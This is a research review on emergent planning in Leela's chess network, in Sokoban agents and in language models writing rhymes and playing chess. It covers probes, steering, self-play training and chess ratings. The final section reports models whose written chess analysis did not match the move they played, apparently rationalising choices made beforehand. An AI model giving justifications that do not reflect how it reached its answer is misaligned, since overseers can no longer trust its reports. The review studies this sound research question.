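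Lin and colleagues describe an extreme case in the newer network. White could give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen, but Leela gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When the researchers removed a white pawn near White's own king, which had no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. Switching off the feature that represented this pawn had almost the same effect. They traced the mating move's low probability to an excessive weight on defence.

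Judging planning from moves alone can therefore underestimate or overestimate it. Someone who saw only the final moves would count the forgotten puzzles as failures to look ahead and p.b.'s solved problems as successes, although Leela may have guessed many of those solutions. Testing more puzzles of the same kind would not correct either mistake.

In normal use, Leela's network runs inside a search program that corrects many of these errors, because with enough simulations the search finds the move that the network discarded. A self-taught language model that wrote only its move would have no search to correct it. It could work out a winning sacrifice in its middle layers and still play a quiet move, so we might underestimate how much it looked ahead if we judged it by its playing strength.

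## Can planning arise when training supplies no search to copy?

Planning can arise without a search to copy, at least in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Networks that learned Sokoban from rewards alone work out routes internally, abandon blocked ones and choose between the rest. The evidence from language models is more limited and mostly concerns planning rhymes. Neither case involves an opponent, as chess does.

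### What Leela's search may have taught it

Leela looks ahead in some positions, but it was trained on the results of a search that also looks ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes how Leela learned to predict the share of visits that the search gave to each move. Suppose a knight sacrifice wins only because of a rook move on the next turn. The search finds the rook move and sends most of its visits to the sacrifice. Training then raises the probability that Leela gives to the sacrifice, even if the player later loses the game. Over millions of positions, a network that represents such follow-up moves should predict the visits better than one that doesn't.

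However, the network receives only the search's final shares, not the steps that produced them. Those shares depend on look-ahead, but the network has to learn its own method of reproducing them.

A language model rewarded only for winning would get much less help, because it would receive just one result at the end of a long game. Training on that result would reinforce the winner's blunders along with its good moves. Look-ahead would develop only if it won enough extra games for training to favor it despite this noise.

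### Learning Sokoban from reward

Guez and colleagues trained their Sokoban agent without a simulator, a search or examples to imitate. Each level had four boxes and four targets on a ten-by-ten grid. The agent could push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner would stay there. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, lost a point for pushing one off, and paid a small cost for every step. Training changed the network's weights $\theta$ in the direction

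$$(g_t - v_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $\pi_\theta(a_t)$ its probability, $g_t$ an estimate of the reward that followed and $v_t$ the reward the network had predicted. Actions that led to more reward than predicted became more likely.

The network has three layers and runs them three times before each action, for nine rounds of processing. It keeps a memory for every square of the grid and carries it over to the next step. After a billion training steps, Guez and colleagues compared it with other designs on new levels:

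| Network | Planning structure built in by people | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| Their recurrent network | None | 99% |
| ResNet (deep, no memory) | None | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | None | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates future steps | 84% |
| Recurrent network without a grid | None | 74% |
| ATreeC | Search tree | 57% |
| VIN | Repeated updates of each square's value | 56% |

The designs with a built-in planning procedure did worse than most of the general ones. With seven boxes, the recurrent network's success rate dropped by only 3.5%. Extra thinking time, of up to ten idle steps, improved its performance by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels but did not help a recurrent network without the grid. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that in a retrained copy this benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It then grew for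 hard levels and shrank for medium ones, perhaps because the agent no longer needed extra time for those.

### Reading and changing the plan

These results describe behaviour, which might have come from something other than planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* looked inside an agent of the same design, trained on an eight-by-eight version of the puzzle. By the paper's criteria, the agent is planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

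They trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if ever, and from which side the agent would next step onto it. A probe given only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for a square did far better than a probe given the contents of that square on the board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

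The arrows changed as the network ran. In one level they first traced a short route that turned out to be blocked, then a longer one that worked. Several routes often grew at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra runs through its layers.

The researchers then edited the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal, in which the agent normally took the short one. To change what the network represented at a square, they added a vector taken from the probe:

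$$g' = g + w_k$$

Here $g$ is the list of numbers for the square and $w_k$ is the probe's vector for a class $k$, such as "right" or "never". The researchers marked squares on the short route as "never" and marked the start of the long route with the direction that follows it. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer they edited, compared with about 30% for random vectors of similar size. Edits to a box's route succeeded in 56% to 81% of levels. The clearest result was in the last layer, where these edits succeeded in 81% of levels and random vectors in 4%.

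This is good evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it is mainly selected examples of plans that improved.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, filled in much of what was missing by studying the weights of another Sokoban network of this design. Each of its three layers has a memory of 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. In 59 of the 96 channels, a high number means that a box or the agent will later move off that square in a particular direction, though some channels combine several directions. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37.

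The network builds a route roughly as follows:

1. It marks the first squares of possible routes next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. It extends each route a square or so at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop the route.
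4. The weights that extend routes also carry these negative numbers back along a blocked route. This erases its last few steps and lets another route take over.
5. If a box has two possible routes, the channels for the two directions suppress each other at the box's square until only the stronger remains.

In one level, a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes started with similar strength, but one soon suppressed the other. Cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

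This comes close to planning in the sense of comparing alternatives by their consequences. The weights that extend a route encode where a push sends a box, so the network learned part of a model of the game without being trained to. But it compares routes crudely, because the strength of a route doesn't depend on its length, even though training penalised every extra step. The agent usually chooses short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose a longer one.

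They also showed that the procedure extends to larger boards. When they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a level of 40 by 40 squares. Memorised routes would not explain this, because the network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

### Rhymes in language models

The nearest finding in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which suggests that it didn't wait until the last word to look for a rhyme.

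The researchers tested whether these features affected what the model wrote. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line leading to "habit". Suppressing both words and adding a feature for "green" changed the last word only when done at the line break. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like", which set up the comparison. In tests on a sample of 25 poems, the model's line ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

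This is strong evidence that the model sometimes chooses an ending and writes towards it, but the study found such features in only about half of the poems it examined. Two candidate endings were active together, but the experiments don't show that the model compared the lines each would lead to.

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku because its weights are private. Tests on open models in 2026 gave mixed results. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, steered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They took the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added it to the model's activations at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line generally switched the rhyme about as reliably as the model normally rhymed. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Google's Gemma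 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Steering at the last word is weaker evidence of planning, because it may only change which word the model has to rhyme with, and the model could still choose its own ending at the last moment. To test this, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word, and had the model complete what was left. The intended rhyme came back more often than chance in every model, so the earlier words had already made it more likely. But this preparation may be short, since in Gemma 2 9B the parts that carried the rhyme forward affected word choice mainly towards the end of the line.

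*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes a similar process in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights. Near the end of the second line, these models look back at the end of the first to retrieve the rhyme sound. Steering the larger models towards a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, but the words they wrote before it didn't make that rhyme easier to reach. The models did plan over shorter distances. When asked to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model represented "accountant" and so chose "an" over "a".

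Larger models don't always plan further ahead. *Where's the Plan?* replaced a model's activations at a poem's line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63% of the new lines then ended with the other poem's rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the effect was close to zero, although a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in both models.

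Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried Anthropic's intervention on four models with at most 2.6 billion weights. In one of them, injecting a word at the line break made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. Replacing the whole state at the line break also had little effect on the rhyme. The other rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the original finding applies, not a refutation, which seems right given how small the models were.

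The positive results for language models partly share the problem with Leela. Language models learn from text written by people, and poets often choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. A model that imitates poems is copying the results of human planning, much as Leela copies the results of a search. The Sokoban agents are a clearer case because they had no planner to imitate.

### What an opponent changes

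In Sokoban the walls are visible from the start and nothing moves unless the agent moves it, but in chess the obstacle is often a good reply by the opponent, which the player has to find. The Sokoban network has no step for finding such replies. It forms routes only for the agent and keeps the strongest, whereas a chess search has to let the opponent choose every other move. The network also works backwards from targets it can see, while a chess player rarely knows in advance on which square the enemy king will be mated.

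The closest test with an adversary is a preliminary one in *Interpreting Emergent Planning*, where ghosts chase an agent through a maze in a small version of Pac-Man. Probes could partly predict where the agent would go over the next 16 steps, and its apparent plans changed more than in Sokoban. The researchers didn't report editing these plans. The ghosts also follow a fixed chasing rule, which makes them easier to predict than a chess opponent.

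Chess also branches far more than Sokoban. A Sokoban agent has four possible moves, so there are at most 256 sequences of four moves. A typical middlegame chess position has 35 legal moves, which leads to about 1.5 million such sequences if that number stays the same. Each of Leela's layers holds 49,152 numbers, far too few to represent every resulting position separately. Any search inside such a network has to skip nearly all of these sequences, as people and AlphaZero also do.

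### How much fits into a forward pass

A network that spends a constant amount of time on each token may still be able to do a small search if it has enough layers. Some critics argue that such a system can't be reasoning in a principled way. They are right about problems of unlimited size, since a fixed amount of computation can't solve them all. Maar and colleagues quote this objection and accept that it applies to planning inside the network, but reply that simpler kinds of planning may still fit within the limit.

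There is some evidence from Sokoban that planning can arise without search to copy. *Interpreting Emergent Planning* also studied a ResNet with 24 blocks, which has no memory and runs through its layers once per move. Its predictions of the boxes' routes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and its predictions of its own movements up to about the sixteenth. The network seems to work out where the boxes should go and then how to get behind them. It had a complete plan by block ten in only two of the four levels shown.

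The number of layers in a network limits how many dependent steps it can compute in one pass. If a network needed two layers to extend a line by one move, 15 layers would let it look seven moves ahead. That happens to match the furthest move Cruz could detect in Leela, though nobody has shown that Leela works this way. The recurrent Sokoban agent can get around the limit by waiting, because its memory carries unfinished plans into the next time step. Taufeeque and colleagues note that it often pauses before it acts and its plan changes faster during these pauses.

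A transformer language model can't wait in this way unless it writes something. It can reuse its work from earlier tokens, but no chain of steps inside the network can be longer than the number of layers, however long the game record is. Writing a token lets the chain continue, because the token enters again at the first layer.

Even in Sokoban, an external search can solve more levels than a network that plans internally. Guez and colleagues' deepest network solved 80% of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a much smaller network solved 94% but took ten hours.

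### Which designs and training seem to help

The results for the network without a grid-shaped memory suggest that this memory helped the Sokoban agents a great deal. Convolutional networks also apply the same weights to every square, so a learned rule for extending a route works everywhere on the grid. All the Sokoban networks with visible plans had this advantage. A language model reads a position as a row of tokens, so it would also have to learn the layout of the board. A bishop's move across the board is also less local than a push to the next square in Sokoban.

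Repeating the same layers seems useful but not essential. A version of the agent with nine different layers, each run once per step, learned more slowly than the three-by-three version but eventually solved more medium levels, 94% against 91.5%. A single layer run nine times did worse. Network size and the variety of training levels also mattered. When Guez and colleagues trained on only 10,000 levels, a small network's success rate was 33.5 points lower on new levels than on familiar ones, compared with 6.5 points for the larger network.

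Whether a language model learns to plan may depend as much on how it is trained as on its size. In ordinary pretraining, the text supplies the right next word even if the model has failed to prepare for it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests that training encourages planning more when a model has to continue from its own output, as in some forms of reinforcement learning. Self-play works this way too, since a model that gives up a knight for nothing has to play on without it. This is a reason to expect more planning from self-play than from training on existing chess games, but the experiments on rhymes didn't test that prediction.

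## Has any language model learned chess this way?

No language model appears to have learned to play chess well from self-play alone. The language models that play well learned from people's games or from chess engines, and the networks that learned only from their own games are not language models.

### The nearest attempts

*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) comes closest on the training conditions. It trained networks from random weights by self-play, without search, human games or an engine. One of its five games was Gardner chess, a version of chess played on a five-by-five board. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) also used self-play without search, and did so on the full board, but it started with a Leela transformer that had already learned from search results.

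Most of the language models had help from an engine. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 120 million tokens, mostly an engine's best moves and lines, and then used the engine to reward the model's answers. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play against an engine and also used an engine to score its moves. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) and Liu's ChessArena project used similar rewards.

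Two language models have reached about grandmaster strength. MAV, from *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, does so by searching, either in text or with a search program (*CHSM8*, 2026). Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen built the other, Queen, by connecting a small language model to Leela's network (*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, 2026).

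| System | Start | Outside chess data | Engine or search in training | Self-play | Help during play | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (not a language model) | Random weights | None | Its own search | Yes | Tree search | Superhuman |
| Ota and colleagues (not a language model) | Random weights | None | None | Yes | None | Tested only on 5×5 chess |
| Miłosz and colleagues (not a language model) | Leela network | None | Leela's search, before this training | Yes | None | About the same as the original network |
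| Small GPT-style model | Random weights | Millions of existing games | None | No | None | About 1,300 |
| Hwang and colleagues | Pretrained | Lichess puzzles | Rewards from a network that had learned from Stockfish | No | List of legal moves | 25–30% of puzzles |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess (Liu) | Pretrained | Chess discussions, games by language models | Stockfish rewards | No | List of legal moves | Below Maia-1100 |
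| Zhang and colleagues | Pretrained | Positions from a dataset or from games against an engine | Engine scores for every move | No | List of legal moves | Better than the baselines; no rating |
| Dionisopoulos and colleagues | Pretrained | Chess exercises | Engine moves and rewards | No | None | Above gpt-oss-120b on several chess tests |
| MAV | Board-game data | Board-game data | Evaluations from a conventional search | No | Search | Grandmaster level |
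| Queen | Pretrained, plus Leela's network | Lichess games and puzzles | Stockfish filters | No, but some games against Stockfish | Leela's network | 2,697 |

Every language model in the table learned from outside chess data. Only the small GPT-style model did so without an engine, and it is far from master strength.

### Rewards from a chess network

Hwang and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning could turn ordinary language models into good chess players. They used three models with between 3 and 8 billion weights (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B) and 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. For each position, the model received the board as text and a list of the legal moves, wrote some reasoning and named a move.

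The training method, GRPO, has a model answer the same question several times and compares the rewards. Zhang and colleagues write the score of answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that question. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. If one of four answers earns 1 and the others earn 0, the scores are about +1.73 and −0.58. If all four earn 0, the model learns nothing from that position.

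Hwang and colleagues compared two rewards. The sparse reward was 1 for the puzzle's best move and 0 for any other move. The dense reward was the chance of winning after the move, as estimated by the 2024 transformer that had learned from Stockfish's scores. With the dense reward, a move that leaves a 55% chance of winning earns more than one that leaves 20%, even if neither is the best.

Dense rewards generally worked better than sparse rewards, which failed completely for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B. The dense reward also beat plain imitation, in which the models learned to name the best move without reasoning first. But all the models stopped improving when they could solve about 25–30% of puzzles, while chess models rated 1,800 solve 66.5%.

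The researchers also tried to improve the models' reasoning by training the two larger ones on 1,000 chess analyses by OpenAI's o3 before the reinforcement learning. The models then wrote more thorough analyses, but their performance levelled off in the same range, and Llama3.1-8B ended up worse than it did without the extra training.

Two further tests suggested that the models had too little knowledge of chess. In one, they received a position and up to five moves and had to write down the resulting position. The base and chat versions all scored 0%. In the other, they chose the better of two moves, and the chat versions were right 52% to 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Hwang and colleagues think that pretraining included too little chess, and that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies knowledge a model already has. They point out that ChessLLM, a language model trained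 on 20 billion tokens of complete games, reached a rating of 1,788.

This explanation is plausible for these models, but it can't apply to reinforcement learning in general, because AlphaZero started with only the rules. AlphaZero did, however, have millions of full games and a search to learn from, while these models had only 19,200 positions. The experiment shows that a short course of rewards isn't enough for a small language model, but it doesn't test what a very long course would do.

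Liu's ChessArena project trained its model on more chess data before starting reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B-Chess learned first from discussions of rules and tactics, then from selected games that language models had played in the arena, and finally through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with rewards from Stockfish. The original Qwen3-8B ranked near the bottom. When given a list of legal moves, the trained version was the best of the models that don't reason at length before answering, but it couldn't beat Maia-1100, which plays at about 1,600 on Lichess.

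### Why AlphaZero's recipe is hard to transfer

AlphaZero's network chooses only among legal moves, but a language model can also write illegal ones. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports an experiment in which reinforcement learning mainly reduced illegal moves. The share of legal moves rose from 38% after imitation learning to 61% in the best version, while the share that matched Stockfish's first choice stayed at 9–10%. At 61%, the chance of ten legal moves in a row is about 0.7%. If an illegal move lost the game, self-play would at first teach such a model little except which moves are legal.

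A list of legal moves would solve this, and ChessArena gave one to most models because they could hardly play without it. The cleanest form of the experiment would leave the list out, but the list contains only what the rules imply and doesn't show which moves are good.

The model also has to know where the pieces are. Most of these studies show it the current position before every move, but ChessArena has a blindfold mode in which the model sees only the moves so far. OpenAI's o3 and a few other models still played competently in this mode. The small GPT-style model learned to play legally almost every time from lists of moves alone, so a language model can learn to track the board. If the referee let a self-taught model try again after each illegal move, even its earliest games would be legal, and it could learn the same skill from them.

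A more serious problem is that each game gives the model only one result to learn from, after perhaps 40 moves by each player and, if the model writes out its reasoning, thousands of tokens. The sparse reward that failed for two of Hwang's models was much more informative, because each move received its own reward.

The model also has to try different moves to learn which are better. Zhang and colleagues note that language models often give nearly the same answer each time, so GRPO has little to compare. They therefore remove the moves the model has already tried from the list and ask again, until it picks the best move or reaches a limit. However, an engine decides which move is best, so the imagined experiment would need another way to judge the alternatives.

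AlphaZero's search helps with both problems, because it tries neglected moves and usually gives the network a better choice to copy at every position. Without search, training can only change the probabilities of moves the model already tries.

The results from Miłosz and colleagues show how limiting this can be. After about 2,000 training steps of self-play without search, their network's puzzle score rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed about the same or rose slightly. Most of the newly solved puzzles were ones it had almost solved before. It learned none of the solutions to which it had originally given a probability below about 5%. When the researchers removed the part of the training that preserved promising alternatives, self-play narrowed to a single opening line. The network was already very strong, though, so it had less left to learn than a beginner would.

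Ota and colleagues found a way to learn efficiently without search, at least in small games. Their network estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of every move $a$ in position $s$, along with its usual move probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$. Training then moves these probabilities towards

$$\pi'(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) + \beta \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\alpha + \beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ keeps the new probabilities close to the old ones and $\alpha$ preserves some variety. Suppose two moves are equally likely and one has a value 0.2 higher. If $\alpha + \beta$ is 0.2, the better move's share rises from 50% to 73%. The method needed as little as a quarter of the training that existing methods did.

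So a language model may be able to learn this way without a search. But positions in the Gardner chess games had 9.5 legal moves on average, compared with about 35 in a typical middlegame of full chess, and an ordinary language model has no output that gives a value for every move. A language model could instead use written analysis to improve on its first choice of move. Queen's training does something like this, using Stockfish to filter out bad lessons.

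The compute required is another obstacle. Monroe and colleagues say that generating games takes by far the most compute of any part of AlphaZero's method. A language model that writes 800 tokens of analysis needs as many forward passes as AlphaZero's 800 simulations, but usually through a much larger network.

According to the leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a game costs about $0.35 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning effort and $3.95 for Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort. At those public prices, playing AlphaZero's 44 million games with the same model on both sides would cost roughly $31 million or $350 million, not counting training. A small model, or one that wrote only its moves, would be much cheaper. But in ChessArena, nearly all models played poorly when they had to move without reasoning first.

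### How well do general models play now?

General-purpose models have become fairly strong at chess. Bhaskar and colleagues had each model play 32 games against a set of eight engines and placed the results on the Lichess scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2,201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2,071. The median grandmaster has a Lichess blitz rating of 2,730.

In contrast, *ChessBench* (2026) ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro first with a rating of only 1,149 and describes the best models as novices. Anthropic's model Claude wrote this summary of a benchmark's results in July 2026. The Lichess Classical leaderboard, which also includes newer models, is largely consistent with Bhaskar and colleagues' results for Gemini. The table shows the leaderboard's ratings in mid-November 2026, with 95% confidence intervals. Gemini 4 Carbon ran at medium reasoning effort and the others at high.

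| Model | Bhaskar and colleagues | Lichess Classical leaderboard | *ChessBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 2,243 (2,038–2,449), 13 games | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 | 2,178 (1,973–2,384), 18 games | 1,149 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 1,996 (1,895–2,096), 61 games | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 1,867 (1,637–2,098), 11 games | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 | 1,587 (1,416–1,758), 23 games | – |
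| GPT-5.5 | – | 378 (258–498), 38 games | 1,119 |

The leaderboard had no rating for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The ratings conflict partly because of their scales. The two higher sets use opponents with known strength on Lichess, while the ChessBench summary doesn't specify what its numbers correspond to. Adding a fixed amount to the ChessBench ratings wouldn't resolve the conflict, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 are 30 points apart on ChessBench and 1,800 apart on the leaderboard.

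Reasoning effort can matter more than the choice of model. On the leaderboard, Gemini 3 Flash is rated 328 at minimal effort and 1,866 at medium. The ChessBench summary doesn't give the settings used for its ratings.

Rules about illegal moves also affect the results. The leaderboard gives a model one more try after an illegal move, and a second illegal move loses the game. ChessBench publishes a "coherence" score, which multiplies the share of legal moves by the share of games with no illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.81, so at most 19% of its games included an illegal move.

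Suppose a model forfeits 19% of its games. Against equal opponents, its score would fall from 50% to about 40%, which would lower its rating by roughly 70 points. Against opponents it would otherwise always beat, it would score 81%, which would put its rating only about 250 points above theirs. A test with weak opponents and strict forfeits could therefore give a good player a novice's rating. The summary doesn't identify the opponents, so this is only a possible explanation.

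The ChessBench summary attributes the low ratings to the models' failure to keep track of the board. Its numbers don't fit this explanation well, because GPT-5.4 had the best coherence score but only the fourth-highest rating. On the leaderboard, 99.7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's moves were legal at the first attempt. At that rate, about one in nine 40-move games would contain an illegal attempt. Competent human players make far fewer such errors, but a model that follows the rules this consistently must usually track the positions of the pieces correctly.

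Other tests put Gemini 3.1 Pro in between. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists a rating of 1,869 for it from another leaderboard in April. Some tests also measure how well a model follows instructions. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), for example, a model must use exactly worded commands to request the board, request the legal moves or make its move.

Even the two Lichess-based tests gave GPT-5.6 Sol ratings nearly 500 points apart, although both used high reasoning effort. That gap is probably too large to be chance. The opponents differed, and the instructions may have too, so most of these ratings are best read as rough ranges. The best general models now seem to play at about the level of a strong club player, and possibly close to master strength.

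Language models still make frequent mistakes at chess. In ordinary positions from human games, Bhaskar and colleagues found that 11% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's moves reduced its expected score by at least ten percentage points compared with the best move. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tested models on 100 new positions, each with a single best move. In December 2025, the best model found fewer than 40% of these moves. The two best of five human players each solved 75% of a sample of 20 positions, but that comparison is now a year old.

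We can't tell from these ratings how the models learned chess or whether they plan. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, from 2023, writes only its move, yet the leaderboard rates it at 1,643, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort.

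## Is a model planning when it writes out its analysis?

A language model is planning if it works out candidate moves and replies in writing and the result determines its move. Writing means it doesn't have to fit the whole calculation into one forward pass. One model, trained on search trees, writes out searches that improve its play. General-purpose models also play better when they write more, but short comparisons between moves seem to matter more than long sequences of moves. Other models write analysis that has little to do with the move they choose.

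### What the text has to do

Suppose a model writes out an analysis of Morphy's problem and concludes that it should play rook to a6. This text is a working plan if it meets three conditions:

- The positions it describes would really arise.
- The model plays the move that the analysis recommends.
- A different analysis would have led to a different move.

A model that remembered the solution could write the same text and meet the first two conditions, so the third matters most. *LIFT* (2025) measures it by changing one step of the reasoning and recording how much less likely the answer becomes:

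$$F(r_i) = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer, $r$ the original reasoning and $r^{(i)}$ the reasoning with step $i$ changed. If changing a step cuts the probability of rook to a6 from 0.8 to 0.2, the step scores about 1.4. A low score is harder to interpret, because if the edit introduces a false claim about the board, a model that checks its work may detect the error and keep its move.

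Written analysis often fails the first condition. An early version of the chess model in *The Weight of Silence* reported a nonexistent checkmate in 28 of 100 test positions, and it explained these mates in much the same words on unrelated boards. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a model that chose an optimal move in tic-tac-toe after writing that the board had one empty square, when it had six. In another game, the model wrote that its move would force a win, but the opponent already had two ways to complete a line. Both remaining moves lost, so either counted as optimal. A good move is therefore weak evidence that the analysis before it was sound.

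### A model that writes its own search

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues built MAV, the grandmaster-strength model in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. It has 2.7 billion weights and the architecture of Google's Gemini models, but they trained it from scratch, only on text about board games. Given a position, MAV lists the legal moves with a predicted chance of winning for each, then gives the best move. Given a position and a move, it writes the resulting position. It therefore provides all the information about the game that a search needs.

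Most of the chess data came from games on Lichess. Stockfish analysed each of the 3.1 billion positions, usually for one second, and its evaluations provided 54.3 billion scores for moves. Schultz and colleagues converted each score $c$, in hundredths of a pawn, into a percentage chance of winning:

$$W = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}} - 1\right)$$

An advantage of one pawn gives about 59%. MAV learned to predict which of 64 ranges this percentage falls into. It also learned to track the board reliably. On randomly generated boards unlike those in its training data, 99.6% of its chosen moves were legal, and it updated the position correctly 99.6% of the time.

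In what the researchers call external search, a program runs Monte Carlo tree search much as AlphaZero does. Where AlphaZero would apply the rules of chess, the program asks MAV for the next position, its legal moves and their values. The search uses no chess engine and no separate copy of the rules. More simulations made MAV stronger:

| Simulations per move | Estimated Elo rating | Average time per move |
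|---|---|---|
| None | 2,923 | – |
| 100 | 2,988 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 3,088 | 114 seconds |
| 500 | 3,131 | 187 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | 729 seconds |

Starting from 100 simulations, each doubling added about 50 rating points. These gains are more meaningful than the ratings, because the ratings come from a scale for fast games between engines. MAV could not have kept to those time limits, and its Stockfish opponents had only two seconds per move.

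In internal search, MAV itself writes the search tree in a single response. The researchers built training trees from positions that Stockfish had scored, expanding up to five of the best moves at each step. They flattened each tree into text in the order a search would visit its branches, then trained MAV further on a mixture of 40% trees and 60% its original kind of data. A request specifies how many moves to consider at each position and how deep to go. MAV produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 test positions.

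Larger trees again led to stronger play, up to the largest tested, which was four moves wide and two levels deep. In one position, MAV at first scored a move to d6 highest. After following its three best candidates one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

### Whose planning is it?

A language model used with external search has the same role as the neural network in MuZero. The whole system plans, but the model only supplies predictions to a search program that people wrote.

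Internal search is much more plausibly the model's own planning, because MAV writes the candidate moves, the positions, the values and the final choice. MAV learned the procedure by copying, but a child who learns long division by copying still does the division. A more serious limitation is that the request fixes the size of the tree, so MAV doesn't adjust the depth of its search to the position.

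It is also unclear whether the third condition is met. MAV switched to the capture on g6 while it was writing, but the switch could have been caused by the extra computation rather than the values in the tree. A direct test would be to alter one of those values and see whether the final move changes as the search procedure requires.

MAV does not settle the question about self-play, because its values and its trees are both based on Stockfish's judgements. It does show that a network with a language model's architecture can track positions and write out a useful search without an outside program running it.

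### When the analysis and the move disagree

Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that a model's early training can determine whether its written reasoning matches its moves. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary language model that made legal moves only 8% of the time. They trained one version mainly to name the engine's best move without explanation. They trained another mainly to write the best four-to-six-move line for both sides and how much it would change the evaluation. A third version trained on the best moves first, then on the lines. All three then went through reinforcement learning, where they wrote out reasoning before each answer but were rewarded only for the answer.

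| After reinforcement learning | Best moves | Whole lines | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 98% | 93% | 98% |
| Average rank of legal moves (1 is best, 0 is worst) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Found the best of five moves | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Found the worst of five moves | 58% | 62% | 64% |
| Reasoning quality, out of 10 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Before reinforcement learning, all three had scored 5.7 or 5.8 for reasoning quality. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, rated how effective, efficient and faithful the reasoning was, and the score is the average of those three ratings. "Faithful" here means that the final answer agrees with the reasoning. On 96 samples, gpt-oss-120b's faithfulness ratings correlated at 0.68 with those of one human grader.

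The version trained on best moves became unfaithful during reinforcement learning, often analysing some moves and then playing a good move that did not follow from the analysis. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that it could choose strong moves internally but was bad at putting reasons into words, so it may have been rationalising a move it had already chosen. Training on lines may have taught the other versions to predict what follows a move, which gave them something relevant to write.

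Training on whole lines does not reliably fix this. In a smaller experiment, with a quarter of the training text and almost no other kinds of exercise, the version trained on lines fell from 5.0 to 2.4 for reasoning quality. In the larger experiment, 25% of the moves by the version trained on lines were trivial, such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board, compared with 12% for the version trained on best moves. The judge also measures whether the written reasoning agrees with the move, not whether it led to the move, so a model that chose its move first and then wrote a convincing justification would get full marks for faithfulness.

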